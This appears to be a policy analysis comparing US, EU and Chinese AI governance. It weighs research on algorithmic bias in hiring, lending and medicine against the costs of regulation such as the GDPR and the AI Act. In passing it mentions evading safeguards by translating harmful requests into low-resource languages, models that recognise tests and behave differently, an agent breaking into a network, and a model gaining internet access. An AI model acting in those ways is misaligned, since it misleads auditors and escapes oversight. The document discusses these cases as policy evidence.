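Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it more positively, as the same core mission under a new name. The center still tests for misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, which supports MacKenzie. But Carvao is right about its diplomatic role, because a body that defends American companies against foreign rules will find it harder to act as a neutral scientific partner.

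The narrower remits may help governments reach agreements on severe risks, because British and American testers can compare how models behave in dangerous experiments without first agreeing about discrimination. The drawback is that neither government's main AI testing body now treats fairness as part of its job.

### One sentence in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

UNESCO's members agreed in a recommendation that respect for "diversity and inclusiveness should be ensured throughout the life cycle of AI systems", from research and design to use and disposal. They suggested achieving this through the active participation of all people, whatever their race, gender, religion or political opinion.

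US officials would notice that "diversity" and "inclusiveness" resemble two of the three words in DEI. They might also worry that "throughout the life cycle" includes training, so a developer that followed the advice could build in the judgements that Trump's order forbids in models sold to the government. They would have less reason to object to participation by people of all political opinions, because such participation fits the administration's complaints about censorship.

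The European Commission would read the sentence as a general version of existing law. Its officials would ask whether a developer's data represented the people the system would affect, and whether anyone had checked the results for discrimination. They would also care about the phrase that follows, "consistent with international law, including human rights law", because it ties a vague aim to rules that courts can apply.

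Chinese officials would probably apply "inclusiveness" to countries as much as to people. They could cite the sentence to support access to AI for developing countries, respect for different cultures and an end to export controls. They could also point to China's ban on discrimination by ethnicity and sex. Participation regardless of political opinion would be much harder to reconcile with a duty to uphold socialist values, but China could accept the sentence in 2021 because the recommendation is voluntary.

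More concrete wording would leave less room for these differences. For example, governments could ask developers to test whether a system makes more factual mistakes for some groups than for others, and to correct any gap. The American order already requires accuracy, the AI Act requires checks for bias, and Chinese rules prohibit discrimination, so the United States, the EU and China could probably all accept a sentence about speech recognition that fails on certain accents. This wording would not settle how an image generator should draw a chief executive, because an imaginary person has no real appearance to compare the picture with.

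## How strong is the case for fairness measures?

The case for fairness measures is strong where they make companies test their systems on different groups and disclose the results, but weaker where they only tell companies to be fair. Supporters usually argue in four steps: automated decisions are less accurate or less favourable for some groups, the people affected often cannot tell, markets do not correct the problem, and governments therefore need rules. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports well the claim that people often cannot tell. It complicates the claim about unequal decisions, because recent language models often show only small gaps between groups, and some favour the groups that critics expected them to harm.

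### Two early studies

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. One product misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their data on 49,618 patients, 6,079 of them Black. The algorithm measured illness by past spending on the patient. Because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. It predicted spending equally well for both groups,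 according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault.

Both studies concern older software built for a single task. Researchers now mostly study large language models, which can read a résumé, a loan application or a patient's notes.

### Hiring

Researchers usually test a model for bias by giving it two versions of an application that differ only in the name, or in some other sign of who the applicant is, and counting how often the answer changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of candidates per model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, selected candidates with typically White names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points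 among American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by up to 3 points and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women.

Gaps this small may depend on how researchers ask the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. However, they used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could rule out a small ranking penalty only in hiring.

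More realistic prompts can bring the gaps back. When *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that, in job advertisements, inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about "cultural fit" led models to penalise them.

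Women still receive lower pay estimates than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models what each candidate should earn. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for male versions than for female versions, depending on the model and the role it played. But the male versions also used words such as "decisive" to describe the candidate, while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

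These studies all simulate hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of 4.2 million real applications, which the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022 using scores from online games. Overall, its software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White ones. That passes the American four-fifths rule, a guideline under which regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. But about 11 per cent of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people.

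The researchers did not measure whether the games predict job performance, so these gaps do not prove that the rejections were unjust, but they are large enough that an employer should have to justify them. They also show that a fair result in a laboratory test of one language model is weak evidence that the many other kinds of software employers use are fair.

### Lending

In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested four models on two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications, changing only the information about the neighbourhood. The original version gave the applicant's actual district, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the altered version gave a mostly White district of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models rejected the original version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic districts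 in New York, where one model rejected 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the altered ones.

The four models were small, and the prompt told them what percentage of residents belonged to minorities, which a careful lender would leave out. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, with no significant difference in mortgage approvals between typically Black and typically White names, though some bias remained inside the model. Lenders therefore cannot know whether their system discriminates without testing the model they use with the information they give it.

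### Medicine

In medicine, the clearest recent evidence concerns income, housing and sexual orientation rather than race alone. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. They also recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. A doctor might have good reason to consider where a patient lives, but it is hard to think of a medical reason to scan a rich patient and not a poor one with the same symptoms.

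Newer models are not always better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

Young and Matthews (2026) found that race and sex made much less difference when they tested models on pain care in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Pain ratings were practically equal across groups. The opioid results were less certain because the smaller of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 per cent of one configuration's answers and 93 per cent of another's.

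Some reported biases may be due to chance. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested three models on 286 cases and concluded that they were biased because ten differences by race were statistically significant. But the researchers made 216 comparisons by race without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about 11 would look significant even if race had no effect on the models' answers.

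Human decisions are also biased, which matters when a hospital is choosing between software and its current staff. A 2026 study of more than 74,000 children's emergency visits found that staff were more likely to underrate the urgency of Black and Hispanic children's cases, according to *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?*. A less biased model would be an improvement, although using it throughout a hospital chain would repeat its mistakes at every hospital.

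### Languages

The gap in accuracy between languages is easier to establish. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. Their answers remained fluent, so a reader might not notice that they were less accurate.

Safeguards are weaker in these languages too. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that models are easier to manipulate into harmful answers in languages with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that the filters meant to catch harmful content score highest in English and that these scores do not carry over to African languages. This is unfair to the people who speak those languages. It also makes models less safe for everyone else, because an attacker can translate a harmful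 request into one of them.

### What tests of political slant can show

Researchers usually measure political slant by asking a model to agree or disagree with statements from a political questionnaire. The results are fairly consistent. All six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) leaned left on three different tests. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models in 14 languages and found that larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left. Some evidence therefore supports the Trump administration's complaint about slant.

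The size of the slant is much less certain. When users in the six-model study presented themselves as conservative Republicans, the answers shifted considerably. The study suggests that models may partly be fitting their answers to the questioner's likely preferences, and that they treat a researcher as liberal. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) varied the language, instructions and answer format across 300 set-ups and found that each could move a model's score considerably. Even a single loaded term can change an answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) swapped one side's preferred terms for the other's in questions on ten contentious topics. Open models switched sides in 16.9 per cent of the matched pairs, and closed models in 4.2 per cent.

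A questionnaire can show that a model tends to give left-leaning answers under certain conditions, but not that the developer intended this or that the model's help with ordinary tasks such as summarising a bill is slanted. It also cannot identify the neutral position, because the political centre in the United States is not the centre in India or Sweden. A government that wants neutral software would learn more from tests with paired prompts.

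### Can people tell, and do markets correct it?

Applicants rarely have the information to detect discriminatory bias, because each sees only one decision and would need to see thousands to notice a pattern. Many do not know that software was involved, according to a newsletter from New York State's comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Being given reasons for a refusal does not always help either. When a model rejected both versions of a mortgage application, Agarwal and colleagues found that it usually gave more reasons for refusing the version from the minority district. Telling the model to be fair widened the gap between the versions in how often it cited "Other", a reason that nobody can contest.

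Companies that buy the software may not notice either. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its own researchers found no worrying gaps, but only in figures that combined all positions.

In theory, competition should help, since an employer that turns away good workers loses money. Publicity does help. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later retested the systems of the three companies named in *Gender Shades* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first study had not tested, still misclassified about 31 per cent of these women. The companies could fix the problem, but the pressure to do so came from outside researchers and reached only the companies they had named.

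The improvement in hiring since GPT-3.5 also suggests that developers can correct a bias without a specific legal duty. Gao and colleagues think changes in training are the likely cause. But many models overcorrected and began to favour the other group. That may be because developers get more bad publicity for one kind of bias than for the other.

Market pressure is weakest where the person affected is not the customer. Employers choose the screening software, and applicants cannot switch to a rival product. Many employers also use the same supplier. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent failed at all ten, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues in partial reply that employers who share one ranking still have vacancies to fill, so they move down the list as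 the top candidates take other jobs. But pymetrics generally used a fixed pass mark, so a candidate who scored below it would still fail after the top candidates had found work.

### Do rules help?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and only 19 audits appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). City officials found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the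 right department.

The law also has a flaw that better enforcement would not fix. The city's guidance lets a supplier combine data from several employers, the same method that hid the differences in pymetrics' results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately.

Ordinary discrimination law may achieve more in some cases. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face a class action over alleged discrimination. Even where such lawsuits are possible, additional rules for AI would help because plaintiffs need evidence that usually only the employer and the supplier have. A duty to test and disclose would make existing law easier to use.

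Requiring a person to approve each decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received advice from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the advice, they chose candidates from each group equally often.

### Why fairness has no single definition

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to flag patients who may have a disease. It tests two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people have the disease, and in group B, 20 do.

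| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, the tool flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People without the disease | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, the tool flags | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| All people flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The tool looks fair in that it finds the same share of sick people in each group and its flags are equally reliable in each. But a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B.

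*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives the usual names for three standards. The tool meets "equal opportunity", because it detects the disease equally well in both groups. It fails "equalized odds", which also requires equal rates of false alarms. It also fails "demographic parity", because it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B.

The hospital could raise group B's false alarm rate to match group A's 20 per cent by flagging 16 healthy people in group B instead of 4. Only half the flags in group B would then be correct. The change would harm group B without helping anyone in group A.

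The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group with the disease, *s* the share of sick people the tool finds, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags make up *sp* of the group, so false alarms make up *sp*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the healthy share, 1 − *p*, gives:

false alarm rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *s* and *v* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never finds a true case. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar one for risk scores. If a score means the same probability in each group, the groups can't have equal average scores both among people who turn out to have the condition and among those who don't, unless prediction is perfect or the groups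 have the same underlying rate.

The problem had already arisen in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Each side was using a reasonable definition of fairness.

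A rule that only requires AI to be fair therefore leaves the most important decision, which measure of fairness to use, to someone else. A company could choose a measure its product already passes, and a hostile regulator could choose one that it fails. A useful rule specifies a measure suited to the harm. For example, false alarms matter most when a flag leads to a fraud investigation, while missed cases matter most when it leads to medical treatment. An international text that promised only fairness would be easy to sign but hard to check, because every signatory could keep its own definition.

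### Cost, accuracy and values

Developers can run paired tests automatically and without anyone's personal data, but checking real outcomes requires personal data that testers often lack. For example, about 60 per cent of pymetrics applicants had not stated their race. An audit law without enforcement, like New York's so far, may impose costs on companies that comply while others ignore it.

Critics are right that fairness can reduce accuracy, as the hospital example shows. In lending, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that machine learning could predict defaults better while widening the differences between racial groups. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that the algorithm Obermeyer studied would be both fairer and more accurate if it predicted illness instead of spending.

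The choice of remedy also matters, because asking a model to be fair is easy but unreliable. Such prompts reduced bias in 67 per cent of GPT-4o's cases in Omar's first study, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, but sometimes made it worse in the mortgage study. Karvonen and Marks instead found the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex and neutralised them, which usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 per cent and left the models' performance largely unchanged.

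The complaint about imposed values is partly right. Choosing a measure of fairness is a moral choice, and the tendency of recent models to favour Black and female candidates suggests that some developers have overcorrected. But using a paired test requires very little agreement about values. The test checks only whether the same application gets the same answer whatever name is on it, so it detects favouritism in either direction. American officials who object to "woke AI" and European regulators who worry about discrimination could both use it. They would still disagree about cases like pymetrics, where the groups get different scores and someone has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

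### Do fairness and safety work compete?

Some people who worry about severe risks fear that fairness language weakens international texts on safety. The Paris statement of February 2025 is consistent with that fear, but the ministers in Seoul had already covered both fairness and severe risks, and the New Delhi declaration dropped mention of human rights without restoring mention of severe risks.

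A better reason for separate texts is that some of the problems cross borders more than others. If an employer in Chicago uses biased software, American law can deal with it, and other governments gain little from a joint promise. But a model that escapes control could do damage anywhere. Language gaps are a fairness problem that does cross borders, because speakers of Kazakh or Mongolian depend largely on foreign developers whom their own governments cannot easily regulate.

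Researchers have a similar argument about money and attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle between AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and present harms, and AI safety, which tries to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. Of the 3,555 papers it classified, 95.4 per cent did not engage with the dispute. Only 32 attacked the other side, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. The high rate of non-engagement is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on hiring software has little reason to discuss loss of control.

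AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. This separation makes duplicated work more likely, but it does not show that funding one field takes money from the other.

Many of the same tools would serve both fairness and safety work. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by changing a model's internal workings, which safety researchers also study to look for hidden aims. Independent auditors need similar access whether they are looking for discrimination or dangerous capabilities, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead either kind of auditor. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an undisguised fairness audit had been for, the models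 identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time.

Severe failures and discriminatory bias are harder to handle with one incident-reporting system. An AI agent's break-in to a company's network can be reported within days. Discrimination in hiring may become visible only after an auditor compares thousands of decisions, none of which looks like an incident by itself. A reporting system designed for severe failures would therefore miss most discriminatory bias, even if its rules covered both.

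## How strong is the case for lighter regulation?

The case for lighter regulation is strongest against rules that put the same paperwork on small companies as on large ones, or that take effect before anyone has explained how to comply. It is much weaker against safety duties for frontier AI, which fall on a few companies that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Europe's data protection law reduced investment in young technology companies, and probably the number of new apps. Researchers have not yet found a similar effect from the EU's AI Act, but most of its duties did not apply in the years they studied.

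Governments make five main arguments for lighter regulation, which support different conclusions. An official who objects to a rule may want to rewrite it, to have no rules at all, or only to have their own government make the decision.

| Argument | Who makes it | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Rules slow innovation | JD Vance | Fewer or cheaper rules, national or international |
| Rules favour large, established companies | Vance; David Sacks | Exemptions for small companies |
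| It is too early to know what to regulate | Michael Kratsios | Waiting, or rules that are easy to change |
| Restraint hands the lead to a rival | Donald Trump | Refusing limits that the rival does not share |
| International rules override democratic choice | Kratsios | National rules only |

### Do rules slow innovation?

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, gave this argument its most influential form in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) summarise his reasoning in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*. Compliance moves money and staff from research to documentation, and the burden grows with each added duty. Rules can also cause delay. A company that needs approval before each launch learns more slowly from its mistakes, and one that cannot tell what a future law will require may postpone investing.

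The best-studied test is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, restricts what companies may do with it, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would probably have been widely used. The researchers estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. The remaining apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

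Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably caused most of the decline. It was removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years, and more than 100,000 apps disappeared in a single day, weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, showed no similar drop, although the same law applied there. This is a serious objection to the figure for exits, but it does not account for the whole effect, because Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

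The evidence on investment is harder to dismiss. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. Once the GDPR applied, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones, and by 34 per cent for early-stage deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). However, the study covers less than a year under the law, and an American investment boom could have produced part of the gap.

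*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) dealt with that second problem by also comparing data-heavy industries with other industries. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the other industries.

The GDPR is a good analogy for some AI rules and a poor one for others. It applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' data, and it raised costs and reduced revenue, the latter because many apps depend on targeted advertising. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, also apply to many ordinary companies. A requirement to test frontier models applies to very few companies and does not stop them from charging for their products.

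Tomić and Dragičević are more positive about European rules. They estimate that regulation explains about 2 per cent of the gap between European and American spending on research and development as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explain far more. European AI patents almost doubled around the time the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and grew faster than American ones.

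However, their comparison of AI patents ends in the year the EU proposed the AI Act, three years before it adopted the law, and their measure of regulation covers whole economies rather than digital rules. Patents are also a poor way to judge the GDPR, because a privacy law creates customers for privacy technology while driving out apps that depend on personal data. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, found no sustained change in approvals or patents for AI medical devices after the Act was announced. They too measured the reaction to a coming law rather than the effect of complying with it.

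### What does the AI Act cost?

Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that there were "no reliable calculations" of these costs, since most of the law did not yet apply. It relies instead on a 2021 estimate of at most about €10,000 for a company that provides high-risk AI, sometimes with a further €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, and up to €600 million a year for all companies together. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of as much as €400,000 to make some systems comply, and an extra 17 per cent on development costs.

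Industry estimates are higher still. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), written for the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the total at €3.3 billion a year. A company of 50 people with a high-risk product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Neither source is neutral, since the Commission wrote the law and the association lobbies against parts of it. But the Commission's €10,000 estimate is for a company that already follows standard business procedures, which many start-ups do not, and Bonefeld-Dahl takes the €320,000 from a study done for the Commission.

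Some of the cost of compliance comes from confusion about what the rules require. The Commission surveyed 44 companies that had promised to comply early, and estimated from their answers that compliance would cost about a third more without technical standards to explain the requirements. That supports the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 also ban more uses of AI and strengthen enforcement by the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so they only partly lighten regulation.

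Officials expected their proposed changes to the AI Act to save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of this comes from dropping a duty to train staff in AI, which they assumed costs €1,000 at each of 222,750 companies. The saving of "up to €5 billion" that the Commission advertised in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) covers its whole package of digital changes up to 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that these estimates count savings and ignore costs. For example, companies would save €148,500 a year in total if they no longer had to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but the authorities might spend more than that looking for wrongly exempted systems.

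Bonefeld-Dahl's best example is a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but gave up after looking at what the AI Act required. That loss would not appear in any patent count. But a camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could kill someone, so a regulator should want it tested.

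Rules can also help companies by giving customers a reason to trust AI, as Kratsios acknowledged in New Delhi. The Porter hypothesis is the broader idea in economics that well-designed rules stimulate innovation. Summarizing the research, Tomić and Dragičević report some evidence that rules prompt new inventions, but say economists still dispute whether the gains exceed the costs.

### Do rules protect large companies?

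Vance and Sacks suspect that safety rules benefit the companies that ask for them. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so a €300,000 bill is a serious problem for a company of 50 people but negligible for Google.

The GDPR had this effect at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* found that the use of outside technology suppliers across more than 27,000 leading websites fell by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement began. The websites were more likely to keep their biggest suppliers, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the market became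 more concentrated, with most suppliers losing share.

Investors seem to have expected the AI Act to help some companies at others' expense. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, looks at share prices around the time the Act was proposed in April 2021. Shares in companies that had a large presence in the EU and were rapidly hiring AI staff did better than others. Size and lobbying did not explain the difference, so the advantage may have come from experience with European rules. A newcomer would lack both that experience and an established company's money.

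Governments can meet much of this objection by exempting smaller developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power, because only a few companies can train frontier models, and they do so once or twice a year. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), one training programme now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Companies that can raise that much can also afford a testing team. The top of Bonefeld-Dahl's range for a small company, €600,000, would be less than 1 per cent of the training programme's cost, and frontier testing could cost several times as much and still be a small part of the budget.

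Licensing threatens competition more than testing does. The proposal for a computing threshold would also allow only developers who submit to oversight to train risky frontier models, so officials could keep a rival out by refusing or delaying permission. Sacks's suspicion is more reasonable about licensing than about a duty to test and report. Loosening rules can also help dominant companies. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that this could happen in Europe, where foreign technology giants already control many markets.

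### Is it too early to know what to regulate?

Kratsios told governments in New Delhi not to focus on "speculative risks". A legislature that acts early has to guess which dangers will matter, and its mistakes may stay in law for decades. But waiting is risky too, a dilemma the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, governments could easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive.

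The AI Act shows that early rules can fail to anticipate new technology or to achieve their purpose. The Commission proposed it before the release of ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They also added a duty to train staff in AI, but the Commission later judged that this duty had not achieved its purpose.

Thresholds can also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes real advantages of measuring the computing power used for training, because developers can estimate it before a model exists and outsiders may be able to verify it. But algorithms keep improving, so a later model may do as much with less computing power. Developers also increasingly use computing power while a model is answering, which a training threshold does not count. The report therefore advises against relying on training compute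 alone.

Late rules, on the other hand, may come after an irreversible decision, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download. After the breaches of 2026, some of the risks are also no longer speculative. Kratsios's argument still counts against detailed rules for superintelligence, which nobody has built, but it counts much less against a duty to contain and report on existing systems.

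Uncertainty is a reason to adopt rules that produce information. The 2025 proposal for computing thresholds would require developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security and share safety test results. Officials can apply these rules without knowing in advance what they will find. Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date or let a regulator revise it, though companies invest more confidently under rules they expect to last.

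Liability is another way to avoid guessing. A company that expects to pay for harm, as Sacks thinks AI developers might, has a reason to prevent it. This works well when the damage is limited and the victims can show who caused it, but badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and so has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Foreign victims may also have to sue in the developer's country.

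### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

According to Garekar, Trump told reporters in September 2026, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way." The worry behind this is serious, because if the United States slowed down and China did not, the world might get the same dangerous models only a little later, from a government Americans trust less, and Washington would lose much of its influence over how anyone uses them.

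The United States leads China in AI. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though China leads in models that anyone can download. The gap in computing power looks wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

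A lead of some months is short enough that delays matter, and how much a safety requirement shortens it depends on which work the requirement interrupts. If the lead is 26 weeks, a law that requires two weeks of tests before each release but lets engineers keep training the next model would shorten it once, to 24 weeks. If the law stopped all training during the tests, a company that trains two models a year would lose four weeks every year, and the lead would be gone in six and a half years. A one-year pause by the United States alone would eliminate the lead before the pause ended.

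Actual delays have been closer to the low end. The Trump administration itself held back two Anthropic models for weeks in June 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. It still released a new flagship in mid-November. American companies kept their lead through both delays.

Trump's argument is therefore a good reason to reject a long pause that China does not join, but a poor reason to reject testing or incident reports. Some duties even protect the US lead, such as requiring developers to secure their models against theft by rivals. Restricting China's access to advanced chips is also a stronger way to stay ahead than sparing American companies safety tests. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that China's Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double,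 to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

Nor does rivalry count against a rule that both countries accept and can verify. Fear of China is then a reason to negotiate.

### Who should decide?

Kratsios's case for national self-determination is about democracy. Voters who dislike a national law can elect people to repeal it, but they cannot vote out an international body, and a treaty may bind governments elected long after it was signed. Countries also differ over free speech, privacy and how much risk to accept, and a global rule would impose one answer on all of them.

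The force of this depends on what a proposal would oblige a state to do.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Could it bind the United States without its consent? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and annual dialogue | Nobody | No |
| Paris Declaration | Nobody in law | No |
| The institution suggested in the Call for Control | Nobody, as described | No |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | No |
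| New treaty bodies modelled on nuclear ones | States that join | No |
| Security Council decision | Every UN member | No, because the United States has a veto |
| EU AI Act | EU members, and companies that sell in the EU | Not the government, but its companies must comply in Europe |

None of these would override an American decision about American law. Ratifying a treaty is itself a democratic act, which in the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. States can also usually leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, allows withdrawal on three months' notice.

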